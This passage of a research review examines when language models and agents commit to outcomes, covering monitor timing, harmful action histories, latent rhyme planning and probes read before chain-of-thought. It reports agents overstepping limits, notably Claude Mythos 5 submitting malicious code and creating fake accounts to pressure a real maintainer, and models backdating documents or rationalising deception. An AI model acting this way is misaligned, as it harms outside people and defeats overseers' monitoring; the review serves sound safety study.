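Their results indirectly suggest how much warning there is. They tested the larger version of the monitor on 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent had acted at least once before the harmful action. The monitor first intervened before the harmful action in about 60% of these runs, exactly at it in 29.3%, and too late or never in 10.9%. Some of the early interventions were false alarms that happened to fall in an unsafe run. The runs may also be too short for a long gap before the harmful action. Runs in R-Judge, one of the three benchmarks used, average only 5.4 steps, according to *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

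GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the three points in each run after reading it to the end. Some first signs may therefore be obvious only in hindsight, although a second model checked the labels using only the text up to each action. More fundamentally, the points describe what a reader can see in the log. The invoice agent may have been certain to make the payment before it looked for the password, or it may still have been able to stop after logging in. Finding out which is true would require resampling the agent from each point.

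Finding the origin of a problem is also difficult for models that read the whole log. Wang and colleagues took 400 safe runs and inserted one to three errors into each, such as skipping a confirmation before a payment. They also added smaller sets of safe runs and reconstructed real-world runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but 45.9 at locating the risky steps and naming their general type, even though a location within three steps counted as correct. Part of the drop comes from having to name the type. The inserted errors are careless mistakes rather than plans, but a plan the agent has not yet acted on is, if anything, less likely to leave a visible trace.

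### How past actions affect the next one

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether an agent that has already done something unsafe is more likely to continue. It gave 17 models 100 short scenarios, each listing three harmful actions that have already happened and offering two safe and two unsafe next actions. In one, a student has sought out, bought and studied a leaked exam paper, and can now report it, hand it over for a ruling, keep using it or share the answers. Each model received every scenario both with a neutral prompt and with one added sentence telling it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history.

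| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

For the strongest Claude and GPT models, a harmful history alone had no effect. The added sentence had little effect by itself, since no model chose unsafely more than 8% of the time when the history was safe. Combining the harmful history with the added sentence reversed the choice almost completely, and models often went further than the history required. In one scenario, a researcher who has been discarding inconvenient survey responses has to hand over the raw data. Nine models chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions looked planned.

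With the added sentence, one unsafe action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two. The unsafe actions always came last, so the experiment can't show whether an early one still has an effect after the agent has returned to safe behaviour. The exact rates are also uncertain. Opus 4.7 chose unsafely 91% of the time in the main experiment but only about 70% of the time in this one, under a condition that should have been identical. Gemini's rate with the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

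The histories are handwritten summaries, and the models had to choose without reasoning first. A real agent reads its own long log and can reason before it acts. These differences might weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

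Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack or went on preparing it in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. By this point, then, the model was almost certain to continue the attack, though a direct instruction could still stop it.

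The main replays all resume just before the submission, so they don't show how the attack became likely. The original test, which ran from the start, allows a rough comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of those 43 runs (21%). The rate in the replays was nearly 100%. The two settings differ in more than their starting point, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attack became likely well before the model submitted any code.

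GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 all frequently continued the attack when they took over from Mythos 5's summary. In 100 new simulated scenarios, which began with failed attempts at the assigned task, they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0%, 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively. These models, too, seem much readier to continue an attack than to start one. However, the rates in the new scenarios count only attempted delivery, and the newer Claude models often suspected that the scenarios were alignment tests.

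One experiment followed Mythos 5 over time. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with 16 additions. As the runs went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This justification became more common after the attack was already close to certain, so it is a poor place to look for the decision.

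None of this evidence is at the level of single tokens. Macar and colleagues replaced whole sentences, Gu and colleagues labelled whole actions, and the AISI replays changed a summary of everything the agent had done. *History Anchors* comes closest, because a model that can't reason beforehand has to name its choice within a few tokens, but the experiment varied only the prompt. Finer resampling is also harder for agents than for a chain of thought, because the researcher has to restore or simulate every file, account and website as it was at the point where resampling starts.

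## Do transformers plan ahead of the word they are writing?

A model could choose the last word of a sentence before writing the first, and keep that choice in its hidden states, where it can't be seen by reading the text. Researchers call this latent or implicit planning. If models do this, they may choose a harmful word well before writing it.

Probes can predict some tokens beyond the next one, but that alone doesn't show that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

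### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations for why a hidden state predicts later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something for later positions to use, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

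Pre-caching can arise because of how training works. The model predicts every token of a training text, and training reduces the total loss, a measure of how badly it predicts:

total loss = loss at position 1 + loss at position 2 + … + loss at position n

The loss at position 20 depends on the hidden states at position 5, since attention reads them. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, therefore favours storing things at position 5 that position 20 needs. Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the gradient. In their myopic training, the model can still read earlier positions, but the loss at each position adjusts only the computation at that position. They then compared the results:

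myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after ordinary training

If breadcrumbs explain everything, the gap should be close to zero.

They first built a task that almost requires pre-caching. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers. At each position it must output, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers, and otherwise the current number. The sine of the current number is useless at its own position, but computing it there means a later position doesn't have to compute ten sines at once. Models with ordinary training learned to do this. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even at p = 0.01, when the model never needs about 90% of the sines.

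Results on real text were very different. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. Ordinary training also barely worsened prediction at the current position. A new model that read the ordinary model's stored states and was trained only to predict the next token reached a loss of 3.26. The breadcrumbs explanation therefore accounts for most of what GPT-2 did.

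In the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. Those runs started from models already trained normally, so the gap partly depends on how much a short period of myopic training could undo the effects of that earlier training. All these models are tiny by present standards, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. The loss also averages over every token, so a model could pre-cache heavily for the one word in ten that has to rhyme and still show only a small gap.

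Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. A feature with no immediate use is therefore not proof that training put it there for later. But without pre-caching, no model learned one of their toy tasks, which required the model to work out which tokens most often followed the token "A".

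### Choosing a rhyme at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet to complete, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

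To see which, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

The team then altered these features at the line break and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. The "rabbit" features had been promoting the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving animal. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

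They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one of the printed "rabbit" successes ends in "hare".

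The rewritten lines are good evidence that the state at a line break can shape everything up to the end of the next line. It is less clear how often the model plans this way without intervention. The injected words did not have to rhyme, so the 70% measures how well an intervention at the line break controls the ending, not how often the model selects an ending there on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or the transcoder missed some of the planned words.

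The model had also not settled on a single word at the line break. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, so continuations sampled from there might end with either word. The ending could therefore be readable and steerable at that point without being settled. A commitment profile could jump only at a word in the second line, such as "like", because the line break was part of the prompt.

### The same test in open models

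Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights, so several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In most of these models, the line break matters much less than it does in Claude.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports experiments that suppressed and injected rhyme features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, injecting "around" at the last token before the rhyme raised the word's probability to 0.457, while injecting it any earlier left the probability near zero. The first version of the paper called that last token the planning site, but changing a word one token before the model writes it isn't evidence of planning. A corrected version reports that intervening at the line break has no effect in these models.

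Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later. Ma and Rui then patched in hidden states from a run with a different rhyme, for example one whose first line ended in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at a single position:

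| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where five attention heads bring in nearly all of the rhyme information from the last word. The other models kept using the last word. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme could be read from the state at the line break, but changing that state had almost no effect. The patching covers only five pairs of prompts, though the difference is very large and steering gave the same pattern.

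In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, but steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees well with Ma and Rui's result, yet Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters upwards.

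Much of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. Steering the last word of the first line may only change the word that the model attends to when it generates a rhyme. *What's the plan?* provides better evidence from the words between that word and the rhyme. Its researchers took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the rhyme word, and had the model fill in the missing rhyme word. It produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, it produced the new rhyme about as often. The coming rhyme must therefore have influenced some of the words before it.

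Hanna and Ameisen set a similar standard, requiring a representation that causes the later word (forward planning) and leads the model to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering the rhyme at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. But the steered lines did not suit the new rhyme any better. With the steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme just as often after the original words as after the steered ones. This test may be insensitive, because the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever words come before it.

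Planning a few words ahead would fit both sets of results. In most of the Qwen-3 couplets that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model used the first line's rhyme word only near the end of the second line. In a few, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that accounted for most of the effect of steering, also mainly towards the end of the line. A short phrase before the rhyme could be enough to make the missing word guessable.

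Model size matters for a simpler kind of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. The smallest two always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely when the model had failed. But size does not explain which position a model uses, because the line break matters in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B.

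Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If the model would have written "a" where the training text has "an", it continues from "an", so it never has to deal with its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text the model writes itself may encourage planning more. Weak planning in small open models is therefore a poor guide to planning in today's largest models, which none of these experiments cover.

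### Telling planning from improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose criteria that researchers can apply to any text. They use features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden activations into many features of which few are active at once. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

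- **Future-token encoding:** the logit lens, applied to the feature's direction, ranks the later token among the top candidates.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature meets the first condition but affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. The researchers answer "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or if subtracting the feature produces nonsense.

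The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions, so by this standard Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one. They then took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma solves, and labelled 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which left room for a sorting rule containing the index 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

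Another of the cases classified as planned looks like a false positive. The task was to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the method traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. In the paper's prompt format, "find" comes before the words that name the task, and the model can't use later words when it processes an earlier one, so the feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing that feature presumably disturbed something more general, and the disturbance was counted as evidence of a plan under the paper's criteria.

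The criteria can also miss plans for a later word that don't affect the next token, because they require that token to change. The method needs the finished text to identify which later token to look for, so it cannot currently monitor a model while it is writing.

### How far ahead does the information reach?

The answer depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on several tasks and compressed their hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the code for the whole prefix (A) and the code for the final-layer state at a later token (B):

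I(A; B) = Σ over a and b of p(a, b) × log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

This measure is zero if one code carries no information about the other. On sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It stayed high when the model had to find a path between two points in a network. On short paths, the prefix carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as expected if the model worked backwards from the goal.

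The prefix also carried information about a correct path that the model did not take. The prefix shared 7.6 times as much information with this alternative as with a wrong path when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. As with "rabbit" and "habit", the model can represent several continuations before it writes one.

This is weaker evidence of planning than an intervention would give. The prompt lists every connection in the network and largely determines the correct paths, so hidden states that only stored the prompt could also share information with later steps. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare the figures within each task and do not treat them as a direct measure of planning.

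There is also evidence that ordinary training leaves models less able to plan ahead than they could be. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to work through several future steps internally before writing certain tokens. It solved 35.5% of full-size Sudoku puzzles, while a model with ordinary next-token training solved 12.5%.

### What early choices would mean for steering

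Suppose a model is writing a reference for someone who failed her exam, and at a paragraph break its hidden state already favours saying that she passed. It writes "Although the exam was hard, she still" and then gives "passed" a probability of 0.95 as the next word. With only one alternative, the entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty) is about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two words. A rule that steers the model only at uncertain tokens would skip "passed", even though that word makes the sentence false.

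Such a rule might also miss the paragraph break, which is itself often predictable. If the rule measures uncertainty about the token after the break, it may select the break because many words can open a paragraph, but that is true of most breaks, whether or not a lie follows. A rule that selects meaningful words would skip the break. High attribution scores on delimiters would not be conclusive, since they can have other causes.

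Experiments on rhymes and code do not show that refusal or deception works like this. A rhyme has a known place and a fixed sound, while a model can refuse or lie in many words and at many points in a reply. The closest evidence comes from template tokens at the end of the prompt, where Huan and colleagues found wrong answers forming in a model told to lie. Those tokens come before the whole reply, so this finding reveals little about line breaks within it. In Merrill and Srivastava's games, the jumps towards deception often fell on sentences that more or less stated the decision. One would not expect this if the model had already decided silently at a delimiter.

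A direct test would be to steer the model at the line breaks inside a reply, sample many continuations and count the lies, then compare the result with steering equally strongly at other tokens. Tracing a refusal is harder than tracing a rhyme because there is no single word to start from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the hidden states that represents refusing, but they note that few researchers have tried this.

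## Is the decision made before the written reasoning starts?

A plan for a rhyme reaches about one line ahead. Some researchers make the much larger claim that a model often settles on its answer or action before it writes any reasoning, and that the chain of thought then justifies that choice. If so, a monitor that reads the chain of thought is reading text written after the decision. Other researchers find almost no trace of a decision until the reasoning is nearly complete. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they study different kinds of prompt.

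### Reading a tool call in advance

Some of the strongest evidence for an early decision comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, and recorded whether the model called a tool. They trained a probe to predict this choice from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. They tested it on two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

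Separate probes trained for later positions did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because a tool call is the right choice in about 57% of When2Call examples, and two unrelated sets of predictions with that share of tool calls would agree 51% of the time. Where the two probes disagree, the reasoning may have changed the outcome, or the early probe may have been wrong.

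Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with a difference of averages, taken from the states before the reasoning in runs with and without a tool call. The table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning switched off | 18% | 29% |
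| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning switched off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated direction, which separates true from false statements, flipped none, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

When steering flipped a decision, the chain of thought usually supported the new choice. For example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons toward a call that sets the volume to 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified such cases by type. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of those the reasoning included invented facts, default values or user wishes. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often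 hedged and repeated itself. Both judges were given the direction of steering, which may have biased their classifications.

This shows that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason, because the steering ran while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, including the decision itself. If the model had decided before reasoning, steering should change the decision about as often with reasoning on as with it off. In three of the four comparisons, steering changed the decision about twice as often or more with reasoning on as in the rows with it off. Much of the effect probably came through the steered reasoning, as it did when Yang and colleagues steered a model away from refusing.

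### When the reasoning adds little

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar experiment on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions and ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:". A probe at the final colon predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning.

Its success depended heavily on the task. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, but ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 for questions about sport and from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, compared with a rise from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. An answer thus tends to be readable early when the model could have given it without reasoning,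 which fits what Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions.

Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. Some steered chains contained a made-up premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contained correct premises but ended in an answer that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take these mismatched answers as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they too steered at every generated token, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the answer word directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success but steering had very little.

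### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is arguing towards a conclusion that one holds for other reasons. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) produced it by adding hints such as "An expert indicates the answer is A" to multiple-choice questions. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave without a hint. They called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer. They excluded chains of thought that mentioned the hint.

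A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning could separate motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the hint and the set of questions. At the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the entire chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

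The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano received only a short description of the task. The early probe also may not be detecting a plan to rationalise. It could tell motivated from aligned responses just by detecting whether the model would have picked the hinted option anyway, which depends on the question and what the model knows. A switch to the hinted option can therefore be predictable before it happens. Macar and colleagues found that a hint typically works by slightly biasing many small choices along the chain of thought.

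Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could recover the option given in the hint. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. This dip resembles the one in the tool-call experiment. It may occur because the state in mid-reasoning mostly represents the words being written. The model could still use the hint afterward, since later positions can attend to the prompt.

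### How much does the wording of the prompt give away?

Before the written reasoning starts, a model computes its hidden state from the prompt alone, so a perfect reader of the prompt could predict anything that a probe of that state can. Researchers want to know whether the model has already worked something out or the probe has only picked up the topic or typical vocabulary. The usual control is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that predicts the same outcome from the words in the prompt. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has worked anything out yet.

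*Why2Speak* shows how much this control can change the conclusion. Its model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, perhaps to correct a wrong deadline. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before deciding, a probe on the state before the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.664 (±0.034), against 0.631 (±0.053) for the text-only baseline, so the difference could easily be chance. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and a probe at the end scored 0.976.

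The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. This confirms that a decision can be encoded at that position and that the method can detect it. But the next token in this copy is the decision, so the probe may only be detecting the word about to be written, which is the confusion Han and colleagues warn about. The score of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning may likewise reflect a conclusion the model has already written.

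The early result is also limited because the test along the chain of thought used only 196 examples, 70% of them for training, so a faint signal would be hard to find. Those examples were shortened conversations, and complete ones did show a modest signal beyond what the text before the reasoning provided. The researchers call the result specific to the kind of context.

Esakkiraja and colleagues compare their probe with probes at other positions, but not with a text-only baseline. This omission matters because the prompts themselves can reveal the outcome. Some When2Call prompts come with an empty list of tools. In the BFCL set, requests that no tool can serve come from one part of the benchmark and solvable requests from another, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. *Why2Speak* reports this problem in its own data. Mixing conversations from two sources inflated the apparent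 early signal, and most of it disappeared when the researchers compared only similar conversations.

A baseline must also have access to all the text the model has processed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used the hidden state from the first reasoning step to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier given only the text of that step scored 0.197 lower. The paper treats the gap as information that is hidden from the text. However, the hidden state also reflects the question, which the text classifier was not given, so part of the gap may come from how hard the question looks.

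### An outcome can be settled before the answer exists

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested for early answers without probes by stopping Qwen 2.5-3B after each reasoning step on 200 school maths problems and asking for its answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time from the question alone, 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% with its full reasoning. Accuracy rose in nearly the same way for a version with 7 billion parameters. After the first step, each model correctly answered fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right.

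Garcia concludes that the model computes the answer as it writes. That seems correct, but a wrong forced answer doesn't show that the outcome was open. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B gave the right answer in 98.7% of runs, so the outcome was settled from the start, in the sense that resampling from the prompt would nearly always yield the same answer. Yet a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than guessing, identifying that answer 17.8% of the time against 18.0% for chance. Its accuracy was still 18.1% halfway through the reasoning and reached only 56.9% just before the line that gives the answer.

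The same could be true of the conversations in *Why2Speak*. A model might reach the same verdict on a given conversation every time because it always applies the same considerations, even if a probe could not read that verdict from any early state. Only repeated runs from each prompt would show whether the verdict varied.

Other studies corrupt part of a finished chain of thought and test whether the model's answer changes. Cox and colleagues did this as a preliminary check. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models mostly didn't need it. Replacing it with faulty reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though those answers could be predicted almost perfectly before the models wrote their reasoning.

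Garcia offers an explanation for results like the latter. When he corrupted the last third of worked maths solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. Corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. But the solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and when he removed that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When the steps were correct and only the final sentence was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1% of the time. Smaller models evidently tend to copy a stated answer. How a model responds to a finished chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence about when it decides while writing its own.

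The same caution applies to a result from autonomous driving. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, and its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the text can override what the model sees on the road, but not that the model's own reasoning normally decides the route. Lin and colleagues do not claim that reasoning is the only source of the decision, and models that they trained to act first and explain afterwards performed better.

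### Pooled prompts and mixed prompts

Even a good text-only baseline leaves the largest source of disagreement in place, which is how researchers choose their prompts. Suppose they have 100 prompts. From 45 of them a model always calls a tool, from another 45 it never does, and from the remaining ten it calls a tool in half of its runs. An ideal probe extracts everything the prompt determines and predicts the outcome of one run per prompt:

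| Prompts | Runs that call a tool | Best possible accuracy before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| All 100 | 50% | 95% |

If p is the share of runs from a given prompt that call a tool, the general rule is

best possible accuracy = average over prompts of max(p, 1 − p)

The AUROC overstates the probe's predictive ability even more. With five tool calls among the ten uncertain runs, the ideal probe would score 0.995 over all 100 prompts but only 0.5, no better than chance, on those ten. It can't predict them from the prompt because they are decided later.

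A study that pools all 100 prompts would report that the decision is almost perfectly readable before the reasoning starts. A resampling study would discard the 90 predictable prompts because their commitment profiles are flat, and would find that the reasoning determines the outcome in the other ten. Each finding would be correct for the prompts studied, but neither would generalise.

Actual resampling studies select in this way. Merrill and Srivastava kept pairs of honest and deceptive runs that share a prompt and therefore a hidden state before the reasoning. Any probe at that position would make the same prediction for both runs in a pair, so it would be right exactly half the time on their data, even for a situation in which the model is honest in 95% of runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues likewise chose prompts with mixed outcomes to locate refusals within the reasoning. Across their full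 set of prompts, the scores of GPT-OSS-20B barely varied between runs of the same prompt, so for that model most prompts probably resembled the 90.

The probe studies by Esakkiraja and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues don't break down their results by how consistently each prompt leads to the same outcome, so it is unclear how many of their prompts resemble the ten. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided this problem by running their models at temperature 0, where the prompt determines the output. Their AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 therefore reflects how hard the outcome is for a probe to predict rather than any randomness in the outcome itself.

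*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reviews several of these probe studies and treats it as established that models encode answers before they reason. That is fair for many tasks, if "encode" means that a probe can predict the answer across varied prompts. Jo's own experiment shows what such a prediction can miss. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs under five system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other six. Reasoning hardly helped, though it seemed to at first because a 1,024-token limit cut off many runs before they reached an answer.

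Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that went on to recommend walking and in 5 of 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated prompts, it was "walk" only 17% of the time. The samples are tiny, and the oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. He suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The oracle seems to have detected the model's usual response to this question rather than the outcome of the particular run. Always predicting "walk" would have been right for 95% of the recommendations but wrong for all ten runs that recommended driving.

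## Do attribution scores find the tokens that change the outcome?

Attribution scores, which rate how much each token contributed to an output, usually need far less compute than resampling, and some steering methods use them to choose which positions to steer. Choosing positions this way only helps if a change at the high-scoring tokens would alter the outcome.

### Five scores

Let f be the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of a particular reply, and let x_i be the vector that represents token i. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information and is often all zeros.

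| Score for token i | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | average of weight(t, i) over heads and layers |
| Gradient times input | x_i · ∂f/∂x_i |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ from α = 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x′ + α(x − x′) |
| Leave-one-out | f(x) − f(x without token i) |
| Shapley value | change in f when token i joins, averaged over all orders of adding the tokens |

The gradient measures how fast f changes when x_i moves by a tiny amount. Integrated gradients adds up this rate along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, in practice using a few dozen steps. An exact Shapley value requires computing f for every subset of the tokens, which is more than a million for a text of 20 tokens, so researchers usually approximate it with a family of methods called SHAP.

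### When either of two tokens is enough

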